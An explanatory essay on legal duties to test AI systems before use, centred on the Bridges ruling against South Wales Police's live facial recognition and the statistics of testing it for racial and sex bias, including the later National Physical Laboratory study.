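# Legal duties to test AI systems before use, and how courts judge the testing

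## Kinds of legal duty to evaluate and the measurements they call for

Many laws require someone to find out how a product, a test or software behaves before using it on people or selling it. These duties come from equality law, data protection, medical device regulation, employment law, negligence and, more recently, statutes on artificial intelligence (AI). Legislatures and judges created them at different times and for different purposes, and no single code combines them. Each duty requires a judgment about how much testing is enough, and courts and regulators have begun to make that judgment for software that learns from data.

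Such software is hard to judge from outside because its behaviour depends on the examples the developer (the firm that builds or sells it) used to train it, which the deployer (the organisation that uses it on people) often cannot see. South Wales Police used facial recognition software whose developer withheld details of its training data for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), held that the developer's secrecy, however understandable, did not excuse the force from finding out for itself whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sexual bias. Nobody had shown that the software had such a bias, but the force lost because of the kind of duty it was under. It would probably have won under some other kinds.

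### Four ways to require evaluation

A legislature can impose a process duty, which is a legal duty to inquire and consider properly before deciding, whatever the decision. The main British example is the public sector equality duty (PSED) in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*. It requires a public authority to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between people who differ in race, sex, age, disability and certain other characteristics. A private contractor exercising a public function owes the same duty.

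Section 149 does not mention testing, but judges have held that an authority without the relevant information has a duty to acquire it, as the Court of Appeal restated in *Bridges*. The authority must do so before it adopts a policy, must keep the matter under review afterwards, and cannot delegate the duty. No official has to approve the result in advance. Courts usually check it when someone sues, and they can declare a breach or set the decision aside if the inquiry was inadequate.

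Where the law requires approval before sale, as it familiarly does for medical devices, the developer must give evidence to a regulator or to an outside body acting with the state's authority. That body reviews the evidence and may refuse approval, in which case the product cannot lawfully be sold. The developer may have to beat a performance goal, a level of accuracy that the developer set before the study began. This kind of regulator does not have to wait until someone is harmed or complains, and unlike most courts, it employs people who can read a study.

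Making organisations assess themselves costs the state less. Before a system is used, the deployer, or sometimes the developer, must write down its likely effects or pay an auditor to measure them, and then keep, publish or file the document. For software that makes or informs decisions, this is usually called an algorithmic impact assessment. The European Union has a similar procedure, conformity assessment, for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. Some makers may carry it out alone, while others must involve an outside body. Where no outside body takes part, a regulator or court may not review the document until later, if at all, and may then impose a fine or order the work redone.

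The obvious weakness of an impact assessment is that its author usually wants to use the system. In *Bridges*, for example, South Wales Police had written a data protection impact assessment, which British law requires before risky uses of personal data. The Court of Appeal found it deficient because the force had written it on the basis that its cameras did not infringe the right to private life, according to the court's *Press Summary* (2020).

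Liability after harm does not come with an instruction to test. A person injured by a system sues its developer or deployer, a judge or jury decides whether the defendant is responsible, and a defendant who loses usually pays damages. Testing is used as evidence. In a negligence claim, for instance, the claimant may argue that a careful company would have run a test the defendant skipped. The prospect of damages gives companies a reason to test early, but they may not learn how much testing was enough until after someone is hurt.

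A process duty also differs from an outcome duty, which is a duty to reach or avoid a certain result. The ban on discrimination, elsewhere in the *Equality Act*, is an outcome duty. An authority that buys fair software without testing it may breach the PSED while complying with the ban, and one that tests carefully but misses a real bias may breach only the ban. The Court of Appeal accepted in *Bridges* that the PSED concerns only process, and said process matters because good processes tend to lead to better decisions and make authorities accountable to the public whatever they decide. The PSED requires an authority to take reasonable steps to learn what it does not know, but not to do the impossible.

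### Judicial review and a trial on the merits

In an ordinary civil trial, each side may call experts, the other side cross-examines them, and the judge decides whose account of what happened is more probable. If the parties dispute whether a program misidentifies Black women more often than white men, the judge has to decide whether it does.

People usually enforce the PSED through judicial review instead, where a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. *Judicial review*, a guide from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, describes it as a challenge to the way a body reached its decision. A body that loses may be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

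The evidence is correspondingly limited. *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) explains that judges usually work from written statements, that cross-examination is exceptional, and that a party needs permission to rely on an expert. Judges seldom consider an expert necessary, because the relevant material is mostly what the decision-maker had before it. An expert may explain technical matters so that the judge can follow the reasons for a decision. An expert may also point out a technical error that a lay person would miss, but only if the error is serious and incontrovertible. If another qualified expert rationally disagrees, the court no longer has a reason to hear the first. In a dispute about bias in a commercial AI system, the other side will nearly always find an expert who does.

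When the written evidence conflicts on a fact that matters and the judge cannot resolve the conflict, the judge treats the fact as unproved, which counts against the party who had to prove it. A claimant who must prove in judicial review that an algorithm is biased will therefore probably fail. It is much easier to prove that the authority never checked for bias. The authority's own files may be enough, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says that courts will admit evidence about whether a body followed a proper procedure. In *Bridges*, the judges did not need to choose between the claimant's expert and the manufacturer's witness, and they declined to do so.

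Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, read *Bridges* as a case about whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing a government algorithm and proving that it discriminates. A process duty requires the government to do the testing. That seems sensible, since a passer-by has no access to the software, while the government at least has a contract with its developer.

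The remedy, however, is weaker. A judge who quashes a decision, which means setting it aside, generally sends it back to the public body for a fresh one. The judge can substitute a different decision only in narrow circumstances, and only where the original came from a court or tribunal. The court can also refuse a remedy even when the claimant proves unlawful conduct. And once an authority has considered equality rigorously, it can decide how much weight to give equality against its other aims. A police force that tests its software, finds a modest disparity and goes ahead for stated reasons may well satisfy the PSED. Someone whom the software misidentified could still sue for discrimination, and a trial judge would decide whether the disparity was real and whether the force could justify it.

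### Counting errors

Under any of these duties, much of the evidence consists of counts of right and wrong answers, and it is easy to divide these by the wrong number. Live facial recognition (LFR) compares the faces of passers-by on video with a watchlist in real time. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert when the score passes the face-match threshold, which the user can set. Suppose a police force tests such a system by putting 200 volunteers on the watchlist and sending them past the camera among 20,000 other people, who belong to two ethnic groups, A and B. The numbers in the table are imaginary.

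| Who walked past | People | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 200 | 180 (true positives) | 20 (misses) |
| Not on the watchlist, group A | 16,000 | 20 (false positives) | 15,980 |
| Not on the watchlist, group B | 4,000 | 20 (false positives) | 3,980 |

Among searches on people on the watchlist, the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share that correctly find them (180 out of 200, or 90%). Among searches on people not on the watchlist, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share that wrongly return a match (40 out of 20,000, or 0.2%). In *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, Science & Technology in Policing explains the two rates as questions of whether the system would correctly identify a person who is on the watchlist and whether it would wrongly identify a person who is not.

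Definitions differ slightly in the denominator. The College of Policing's guidance for British forces, *Key performance metrics* (2022), divides false alerts by the number of people who pass the camera. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which regularly runs large tests of facial recognition software, divides false positives by the number of searches. On a busy street the choice hardly matters, because almost nobody who passes is on the watchlist.

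The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on how many listed people walk by. In the table, 40 of the 220 alerts are false, or 18%. If the same system were used on an ordinary street where 20,000 unlisted people and only ten listed ones walked by, it would produce about nine true alerts and 40 false ones. More than four in five alerts would be wrong, although the software would be as accurate as before. The false positive rate would still be 0.2%, because it divides the 40 false alerts by the 20,000 unlisted people, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even as a campaigner correctly complained that most alerts were mistakes.

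Comparisons between groups can mislead in the same way. Groups A and B each produced 20 false alerts, but group B is a quarter of the size of group A. Its false positive rate is therefore 0.5%, against 0.125% for group A, so an innocent person from group B is four times as likely to set off an alert. The tester cannot see this from the alerts alone and also needs the number of people from each group who walked past. A live system that deletes the faces of people who trigger no alert leaves no record of that number. The true positive rate is also hard to measure, because nobody knows which wanted people the system missed. The College of Policing says that a force can measure it only by "seeding" known people, such as its own staff, into a watchlist and counting how often the system finds them.

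Both rates depend on the threshold, and raising it produces fewer false matches but also fewer true ones. In the imaginary test, a higher setting might reduce false alerts from 40 to 10 and true alerts from 180 to 150, for an FPIR of 0.05% and a TPIR of 75%. The College of Policing advises a false alert rate of 0.1% or less in most scenarios, so only the higher setting would pass, though it would miss 30 more people. How to weigh missed people against false alerts is a policy judgement, and the College leaves the acceptable level to the senior officer responsible. The length of the watchlist also matters, because the software compares each face with every image on it. In NIST's approximation, the expected number of false positives grows in proportion to the length of the list. An accuracy figure is therefore close to useless as evidence unless the threshold and watchlist size are reported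 with it.

### Chance and validation

A test covers a sample of people, and another sample would have given slightly different rates. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the measured rate. If testers repeated the study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Group B had 20 false alerts among 4,000 people, a rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 0.8%. Two false alerts among 400 people would give the same rate, but the interval would run from under 0.1% to about 1.8%, too wide to support many conclusions.

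Courts have often defined confidence intervals incorrectly. Kaye and Stern (2025) try to correct this in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges. One mistake is to think that 95% of repeated studies would give results inside the interval before the court. Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* quotes their warning that a chapter in the manual's previous edition may have given readers that impression.

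Statistical significance concerns only how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data if there were no real difference between the groups. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when this would happen less than 5% of the time. If groups A and B had the same false positive rate, group B would produce 20 or more of the 40 false alerts only about twice in 100,000 tests, so the difference is significant. In a test a tenth the size, with two false alerts in each group, chance would give group B at least two of the four about 18% of the time, so the same fourfold gap would not be significant.

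A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore mean that the system is fair or that the test was too small to detect a difference. Science & Technology in Policing uses the phrase to describe a recent British police test. A court that sees this phrase needs to ask how large a difference the test could have detected. Courts need to be just as careful with a perfect score. Kaye and Stern describe a small experiment in which firearms examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and made no false matches. Examiners who wrongly matched 5% of such pairs would still make no mistakes in 45 comparisons about one time in ten.

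None of these calculations can show that a test measured the right thing. That takes validation, which is evidence that a test, score or model measures what it is used to measure, in the people it is used on. Statisticians call a measurement reliable when repeating it gives the same result, and valid when it measures what it is supposed to. (Judges often use "reliable" to mean that they can rely on something.) Kaye and Stern give the example of the polygraph, which may record pulse and blood pressure consistently but is a valid lie detector only if those readings rise and fall with lying. A breathalyser is easier to validate, because scientists can compare its readings with the alcohol in blood samples.

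For facial recognition, validation includes checking that a laboratory result holds on the street. The College of Policing calls NIST's public tests a good starting point but expects each force to understand how they relate to its own system. It also says that measuring accuracy on operationally realistic data will usually be informative. Hiring tests are harder to validate because there is no objective result, such as a blood sample, to check them against. The natural measure is how well people later do the job, which employers mostly know from supervisors' ratings. If the supervisors were biased, a hiring model can predict their ratings very accurately and still predict job performance poorly.

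## The Bridges ruling on police facial recognition

South Wales Police began a trial of live facial recognition (LFR) in 2017 using NeoFace Watch, a program licensed from the Japanese company NEC. Officers mounted cameras on vans, posts or poles, and the program compared each face that came into range with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, whose images came mostly from the force's custody photographs. The force used the system about 50 times up to April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Almost all of them belonged to people of no interest to the police, as the Court of Appeal noted in its judgment of August 2020 (2020 EWCA Civ 1058, paragraphs 10 to 16).

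Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, says he passed within about ten feet of the police van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street in Cardiff, on 21 December 2017. The watchlists that day held 919 people, including in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The system produced ten alerts, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests (paragraphs 26 and 27). In March 2018 Bridges was at a protest outside an arms fair while the cameras were running. He was not on any watchlist and objected to the cameras scanning him at all. Backed by Liberty, a campaigning organisation, he applied for judicial review, relying on the right to private life, data protection law and the PSED.

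The force did not dispute that its cameras had scanned Bridges. Both sides treated the claim as a way to get early guidance before other forces adopted the technology, and they agreed not to seek costs from each other. In *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument*, his lawyers, Squires, Wills and Goulding (2020), said they thought it was the first case in the world on whether automated facial recognition is lawful.

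Bridges's equality claim was narrow. His lawyers argued that facial recognition programs often make more mistakes with women and with black people, that newspapers and academics had reported this for years, and that the force had never looked into it. They did not allege that NeoFace Watch itself was biased (paragraph 165), and they could hardly have proved it. Their expert cited a paper in which the error rate for dark-skinned women was more than 40 times that for lighter-skinned men. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, reported a similar result for software that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Picking a face out of a watchlist is a different task, so such a figure is a reason to test a police system but weak evidence of what the test would find.

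### Why the force won at first

Bridges lost on every ground in the High Court. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), a Divisional Court of two judges held that the force had shown due regard to equality. They relied partly on an equality impact assessment that the force had completed in April 2017, as the trial was starting. According to Squires, Wills and Goulding, the force wrote in the assessment that the system could not affect people differently according to race or sex, because "AFR does not define race" (AFR stands for automated facial recognition), and that no fuller assessment was necessary.

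That answer deals only with direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of their race or sex. Indirect discrimination happens when an authority applies the same rule or tool to everyone and this puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Software that never records anyone's race can still discriminate indirectly if it confuses black faces with one another more often than it does white faces. The force had not considered that possibility.

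The judges thought the force had no need to check whether the program, NEC's NeoFace Watch, was biased. In April 2017 the force had no specific reason to suspect that it worked better on some groups than on others, they said, and two years later there was still no firm evidence that it did (paragraphs 153 and 157 of their judgment). Bridges's expert, Anil Jain, a professor of computer science at Michigan State University, explained that a system's accuracy depends heavily on the images its developer trains it with, and that bias is a feature of common systems. But he had not seen NEC's training images and could not comment on NeoFace Watch. Without those images, he said, the force would find it difficult to confirm whether the technology was biased. The judges replied that "the opposite is, of course, also true", and found "an air of unreality" in the whole complaint.

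The judges were also reassured because an officer looked at every match before anyone acted on it, and because another officer, PC Dominic Edgell, had reviewed a year of alerts and reported no bias. They said the force might wish to consider investigating further, but did not think the law required it to.

Elsewhere in the same judgment, they drew on PSED cases to explain how closely a court should examine an authority's data protection assessment. A court should intervene if the authority started from something demonstrably false or did the work in a way that was clearly lacking, but should not second-guess a conscientious assessment (paragraph 146). This is a sensible way to review an assessment that an authority has made, but it works badly when the authority never considered the question, because an authority that knows little about its software will seldom have a specific reason to suspect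 it. Maxwell and Tomlinson object that the Divisional Court allowed the government to remain unaware of credible risks by not gathering evidence.

### The principles and the standard

The Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed on the equality ground. Its three judges noted that the Divisional Court had cited no earlier cases on the public sector equality duty, and they took their principles from *Bracking*, a 2013 case against the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions. An authority must fulfil the duty before making a decision, continue to fulfil it afterwards, and not delegate it. The duty may also require the authority to acquire information, which will often mean consulting the groups affected. The judges stressed that an authority must fulfil the duty "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind", not by ticking boxes. The authority decides how much weight to give each factor,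 but only once a court is satisfied that it has considered equality rigorously (paragraph 175).

South Wales Police had never reached the stage of weighing anything. The parties agreed that the PSED is a process duty, and the judges thought such duties were also valuable in this context because they reassure people of every race and both sexes that someone considered their interests before adopting a policy (paragraph 176). They traced the duty to the 1999 report of the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whose case the Metropolitan Police had mishandled. Until then, the law on race had mostly penalised people proven to have acted unlawfully. After the inquiry found institutional racism, Parliament required public bodies to look for problems in their own practices without waiting for anyone to prove fault (paragraphs 177 and 178). By demanding firm evidence of bias,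 the Divisional Court had in effect returned to the old approach.

The PSED's requirements depend on the context. The duty "does not require the impossible", but an authority must take "reasonable steps to make enquiries about what may not yet be known" about how a policy may affect people of different races and sexes (paragraph 181). The judges accepted that nobody had produced evidence of bias in NeoFace Watch, but said that to rely on this was "to put the cart before the horse" (paragraph 182), because the duty is meant to stop an authority from inadvertently overlooking information it should consider.

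An authority cannot enquire into everything, so something has to prompt the enquiry. In *Bridges* it was Jain's general evidence that programs of this kind can be biased (paragraph 199). The Divisional Court had discounted the same evidence because it was general. The two courts disagreed mainly about whether a known weakness in a type of technology obliges a buyer to check its own copy. For facial recognition, the Court of Appeal's answer that it does is hard to fault, because the risk was public knowledge and the police were using the results to decide whom to stop.

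### The human check

Before officers stopped anyone, at least two people, one of them a police officer, had to agree to act on the software's match. The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why this did not satisfy the PSED (paragraph 185). First, the duty concerns what the force found out before deciding, and the human check was part of what it decided to do. Second, people also make mistakes, especially in recognising strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about identification evidence. Third, the check did not show whether the software was biased, which was Bridges's complaint.

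On Queen Street, two of the ten alerts were false, and the judges recorded that "in one of those cases there was no intervention" (paragraph 26). This implies that in the other case officers accepted the software's mistake and approached the wrong person.

A force could still reasonably count a human check in favour of going ahead if it had tested its software, found a small disparity and then measured how many false matches its operators rejected. Nobody in *Bridges* had measured how well the operators did, or whether they did equally well with faces of every race.

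### Edgell's statistics

Edgell had reviewed the alerts from deployments between the 2017 Champions League final and June 2018. Of the 290 alerts, 82 were correct and 208 were false. He classed 98% of the people in the correct alerts, and 98.5% of those in the false ones, as "white north European". Because the two percentages were almost the same, he concluded that he had seen no racial bias (paragraphs 187 to 190).

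The comparison cannot support that conclusion. The number of correct alerts depends on which people on the watchlist happened to turn up. The false alert rate for each group depends on how many of its members who were not on the watchlist walked past, which Edgell could not know because the system had deleted their facial data.

His own figures show how much this matters. He classed the people in about 205 of the 208 false alerts as white north European. Suppose the other three were all non-white and that 400,000 people passed the cameras. The two crowds below are invented.

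| Share of the crowd that is non-white | White people | Non-white people | False alerts per 10,000 white people | False alerts per 10,000 non-white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 388,000 | 12,000 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5% | 398,000 | 2,000 | 5.2 | 15 |

If 3% of the crowd was non-white, the software wrongly flagged white people about twice as often as non-white people. If 0.5% was non-white, it wrongly flagged non-white people almost three times as often as white people. Edgell would have counted the same alerts in both cases. The ratio between the two groups' error rates depends on the crowd's make-up, not its size, and the rates are equal when about 1.4% of the crowd is non-white.

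Three errors are too few to settle the matter, even with a full count of the crowd. In the crowd that is 0.5% non-white, software with the same false alert rate for every race would produce three or more false alerts on non-white people about 9% of the time, so the threefold gap would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The force needed a test that included enough people from minorities to reveal a difference if there was one.

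The figures for men and women have the same flaw, although they look worse for the force. Of 188 alerts on men, 124 (66%) were false, and of 102 alerts on women, 84 (82%) were false. Yet if equal numbers of men and women walked past, an innocent woman was less likely than an innocent man to set off an alert, since there were 84 false alerts on women and 124 on men. Edgell attributed many of the women's false alerts to two women on the watchlist whom the software's provider would call "lambs", people with such generic features that the software matches them unusually often. That may explain the errors, but other women were still wrongly matched. As the High Court had recorded (paragraph 155 of its judgment), Jain said that a proper study would compare the similarity scores of men and women whether or not they triggered an alert.

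The Court of Appeal accepted that the force could not know the make-up of the crowd, because it deleted the faces to protect people's privacy. But the court said the software might still have a built-in bias, "which needs to be tested", and that Edgell was not an expert in its technical side (paragraph 191). The judges did not mention here that the force kept its ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days, which somebody might have used to estimate the crowd's make-up roughly. A better method is to recruit volunteers whose race and sex the testers know, as the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, later did.

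### The manufacturer's assurances

The force also relied on evidence from Paul Roberts, head of facial recognition at a subsidiary of NEC. Roberts said that the training images contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities from around the world, and that NEC took great care over this. NEC would not release the exact make-up, scale or sources of the images, which were commercially sensitive. Jain answered that nobody could rule out bias from such a description (paragraphs 195 to 198).

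The judges did not decide which of them was right. They noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement in response to the lawsuit, not to fulfil its duty (paragraph 194). They decided the equality ground on their finding that the force had never sought to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the program did not have an unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex (paragraph 199). NEC's wish for secrecy might be understandable, but it did not relieve the police of their duty.

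A force in this position can negotiate for access before it signs a contract. Squires, Wills and Goulding pointed out that South Wales Police did not appear to have asked for access to the training data, even on confidential terms. The Metropolitan Police also named vendors' reluctance to share information as a difficulty, according to *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice System* (2022).

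A police force can also test the software without seeing inside it, by running known faces through the finished program and counting the errors. This is better evidence than a list of training images, because a program trained on a balanced set of faces can still make more mistakes on some groups. Training data can help explain a disparity, but measuring its size requires the program's results. The court's reasoning on this point is a little confused. The judges wrote that NEC would not divulge the details "so that it could be tested", as if a tester needed the training data, and Jain's evidence encouraged this view. Their ruling still leaves room for this kind of test, since they would have accepted either direct checking or independent verification.

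### The plea that this was only a trial

The Divisional Court had thought it was enough for the force to keep reviewing events as they unfolded during a trial of the technology. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong in law. The public sector equality duty (PSED) applies to a trial as it does to anything else, and if anything it is "all the more important" to acquire the relevant information before or during one (paragraph 200).

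The force's position has some merit, since one purpose of a trial is to find out what nobody yet knows. But the people on Queen Street were real shoppers, and officers could stop or arrest them. The force also could not have learned from its trial whether the software was biased, however long the trial ran, because it kept no record of who passed the cameras and had no volunteers of known identity.

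The judges concluded that the force had "not done all that they reasonably could" (paragraph 201). This sounds stricter than the "reasonable steps" of paragraph 181, and they did not explain the difference. Maxwell and Tomlinson regard it as arguably stricter than ordinary judicial review too, where a court intervenes only if a public body's decision about how far to investigate was unreasonable. The judges also gave other forces non-binding advice, saying they "would hope" that all police forces intending to use the technology would want to satisfy themselves that they had done everything reasonable to make sure the software was free of racial or gender bias.

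### Data protection and the remedy

Bridges also won on data protection, though the court said little about testing on that point. The Court of Appeal had already held that the force's use of LFR breached the right to private life, because its officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had written its impact assessment on the assumption that there was no breach, so the assessment did not comply with section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 (paragraphs 152 and 153).

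Counsel for the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, argued that the data protection impact assessment failed to address possible racial and gender bias. The judges held that this fell outside the ground of appeal (paragraph 150). They therefore did not decide whether such an assessment must cover bias or contain test results.

The only remedy was a declaration that the force had breached the right to private life and the PSED, on the two days in question and "on an ongoing basis". On data protection, the declaration covered only the ongoing use, because the 2018 Act was not yet in force on either day. The parties agreed that a declaration was enough but not on its wording, and the judges preferred the force's version (paragraph 210). The sealed order in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) contains no award of costs. The court did not order the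 force to test its software, publish anything or stop using LFR for good. A passer-by could not have sued for damages under the PSED, because people can enforce it only through a public law claim, as Garden Court Chambers' *The Public Sector Equality Duty* (2021) explains.

The force did not appeal. It said it would resume deployments once it was satisfied it could meet the court's specific points. Professional Security reported that the chief constable, Matt Jukes, said the force had commissioned academic analysis of bias in 2019 and that the work had now restarted after the pandemic disrupted it. The 2019 commission came about two years after the force first used the cameras on the public.

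### What the judges left open

Under the judgment, the results of testing a police facial recognition system must cover race and sex, someone with the right expertise must be involved, and a count of alerts is not enough. The judges did not specify a measure of error, how many people a test should include, which face-match threshold it should use, or how closely it should resemble a real street.

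The court also did not define "unacceptable bias". The phrase implies that some bias is acceptable, but a force cannot tell from the judgment whether a false positive rate twice as high for one group as for another would be acceptable. Under *Bracking*, the force largely decides this itself once it has the facts, subject to the separate ban on discrimination.

Two documents in the annex to the judgment might have helped the judges define adequate testing, but they used neither for this. The government's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which police forces must have regard to, said that facial recognition should be "suitably validated" (annex, paragraph 32). The force's own operating procedures set a maximum false alert rate of one in 1,000 (annex, paragraph 38). That limit would not have helped much with bias, because it applied to everyone together. In the invented crowd that is 0.5%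 non-white, the overall rate is about 0.5 in 1,000, which is within the limit, but the rate for non-white people is 1.5 in 1,000, which is above it.

Roberts said that NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm every year (paragraph 196). Test results for one version may not hold for the next. The PSED is a continuing duty, but the judges did not say whether each version needs a new test.

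### A duty to test or a duty to keep records

Commentators disagree about how much the ruling will make public bodies do. Maxwell and Tomlinson read it as imposing a real duty to investigate, at least where there is a credible risk of discrimination. They stress that the judges looked closely at what information the force needed and who was competent to assess it, and infer that an authority must examine its algorithm rigorously or have an independent expert do so. Goulding, one of Bridges's lawyers, likewise called the ruling a "robust defence of duty" in a talk titled *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections*.

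*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) applies the duty to procurement. It suggests that a public body is unlikely to comply if it buys a tool without asking the supplier whether it is calibrated within groups, meaning that a given score indicates the same probability for members of each group. This is a reasonable extension of the ruling, but the judges did not discuss calibration. The paper also notes that private firms, such as lenders that use software to predict credit risk, have no equivalent duty to investigate in advance.

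Zalnieriute (2021), in *Burning Bridges*, thinks the ruling achieved much less. She describes the court's requirements as "minimal formalistic requirements" and criticises the judges for not demanding transparency from the police or from the companies whose trade secrets shield the technology. She thinks the decision makes mass surveillance more legitimate, because the judges also found the force's use of LFR a proportionate way to enforce the law. The police reaction gives her some support. South Wales Police said that nothing in the judgment fundamentally undermined its use of facial recognition, and that the ruling would strengthen work already under way on its policies. On privacy, the Human Rights Law Centre's *Police use of facial recognition technology infringes European Convention on Human Rights* reads the judges as indicating that a suitable code of practice would probably cure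 the breach, so better written policies may well be enough.

Paperwork is less likely to satisfy the equality duty. South Wales Police already had an equality assessment, an officer's statistical review and a statement from the manufacturer, but it lost because none of them could show whether the software was biased. A future authority with more documents of the same kind should lose too. However, Zalnieriute is right that the ruling does not require an authority that commissions a competent test to make the results public.

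Much also depends on whether anyone goes to court. Bridges had Liberty's lawyers and a leading biometrics expert, Jain, without whose evidence the judges might not have seen what was wrong with Edgell's figures. The Equality and Human Rights Commission said in slides for a conference on AI and equality law that British cases about AI were rare, perhaps because they are risky and expensive to bring. Goulding listed expert evidence among her closing points for practitioners and conceded that there are "limits still to PSED". *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools Deployed in the Criminal Justice System* points out that individual police forces may also lack the skills and money to verify that a program is unbiased. Several forces send their data tools to ethics committees, whose members can ask good questions, but measuring a tool's error rate requires testing it.

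Facial recognition was also an easy case in one respect, because researchers had already documented bias in similar programs. Maxwell and Tomlinson ask what will happen when an authority buys a new kind of algorithm that nobody has studied. A court might require the same expert analysis, or it might ask for less because there is less evidence of risk. They favour requiring the same analysis, and the court's reasoning about the cart and the horse supports them. If courts asked for less, authorities would have the weakest incentive to test unfamiliar systems.

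## How police facial recognition was tested after Bridges

After *Bridges*, a British police force had to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, but the judges had not said how. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), which both used NEC's NeoFace, hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to measure any bias. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results, which came from tests on the faces of about 400 volunteers. NPL has since tested three other companies' software on the same faces, so much of the public evidence about bias in British police systems comes from this one group.

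### The street test

Mansfield's team recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, mostly from agencies that supply acting extras, with some police cadets to represent teenagers. The group included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 white people. They mixed with the crowds on five days in July and August 2022 while the police were running live facial recognition cameras. Three of the sessions were on Oxford Street, one was at Piccadilly Circus and one was on Queen Street in Cardiff, where Edward Bridges had passed the van. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, wearing a barcoded badge that staff scanned after every pass. This gave the team data on about 4,000 passes by people whose race, sex and age it knew, which South Wales Police had never had.

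The volunteers were not on the police's watchlists, because alerts on them would have disrupted the operation. The team saved the video and replayed it through NeoFace later. To measure false positives, it used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs from the Met, with roughly 30,000 in each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men, and Asian, Black and white women). No volunteer was on this list, so any match of a volunteer was a mistake. To measure true positives, the team added the volunteers' photographs and counted how often the software recognised the volunteers. The team ignored matches with passers-by, since nobody could check those.

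The Met had never used a list of more than 10,000 images on the street. Mansfield chose a much longer one because false matches are rare, and a longer list produces enough of them to measure their rate. He then divided that rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000. He ran the video at face-match thresholds from 0.56 to 0.64, a range that includes NeoFace's default of 0.60.

The test conditions were realistic in some ways and favourable to the system in others. Volunteers could wear sunglasses and hats, but staff had asked them not to look down at their phones, and their watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old. In Cardiff the temperature reached 33°C and the cameras failed. With the replacement, the software recognised far fewer people until the team changed its face-detection settings and ran the video again. The team also loosened the settings for London, which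 raised the true positive rate at a threshold of 0.60 from 85% to 89%. Mansfield's headline figure of 89% therefore describes a system that the team had tuned on the same footage it used for the test.

### What counted as equitable

Mansfield called a system "equitable" if its performance did not vary between groups (for instance, because it made no false matches), if the variation was not statistically significant at the 5% level, or if the variation was real but made virtually no difference to people on the street.

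The significance criterion is weak because almost any software will pass it if the test is small enough. The practical effect criterion is better, but Mansfield did not say how large a difference would matter.

### Results by threshold and group

The table gives the main live results. The last three columns count people with at least one false match, not the matches themselves.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, list of 178,000 | Estimated FPIR, list of 10,000 | Asian | Black | White |
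|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| *Share of passes* | | | | 26% | 29% | 45% |

At a match threshold of 0.60 with a watchlist of 10,000, about one in 6,000 people not on the list would set off an alert. On an average day of the study in London, about 30,000 people walked past, so there would be about five false alerts. Older versions of NeoFace had a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, even on shorter lists.

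Mansfield found no significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at match thresholds of 0.60 or above. At 0.56, Black volunteers had significantly more than their share of the false matches. He recommended that forces use a threshold of 0.60 or higher where they could.

He also estimated false match rates for each group on a list like the Met's. He ran still photographs of the volunteers against the long list, counted the false matches to each of its six equal groups (Asian women, Asian men and so on), and rescaled each count to that group's share of the Met's arrests.

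| Group | TPIR at 0.60, live video | Estimated FPIR at 0.60 | Estimated FPIR at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 91% | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| Asian men | 90% | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Black women | 83% | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 920 |
| Black men | 90% | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 1,000 |
| White women | 89% | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| White men | 88% | under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,800 |

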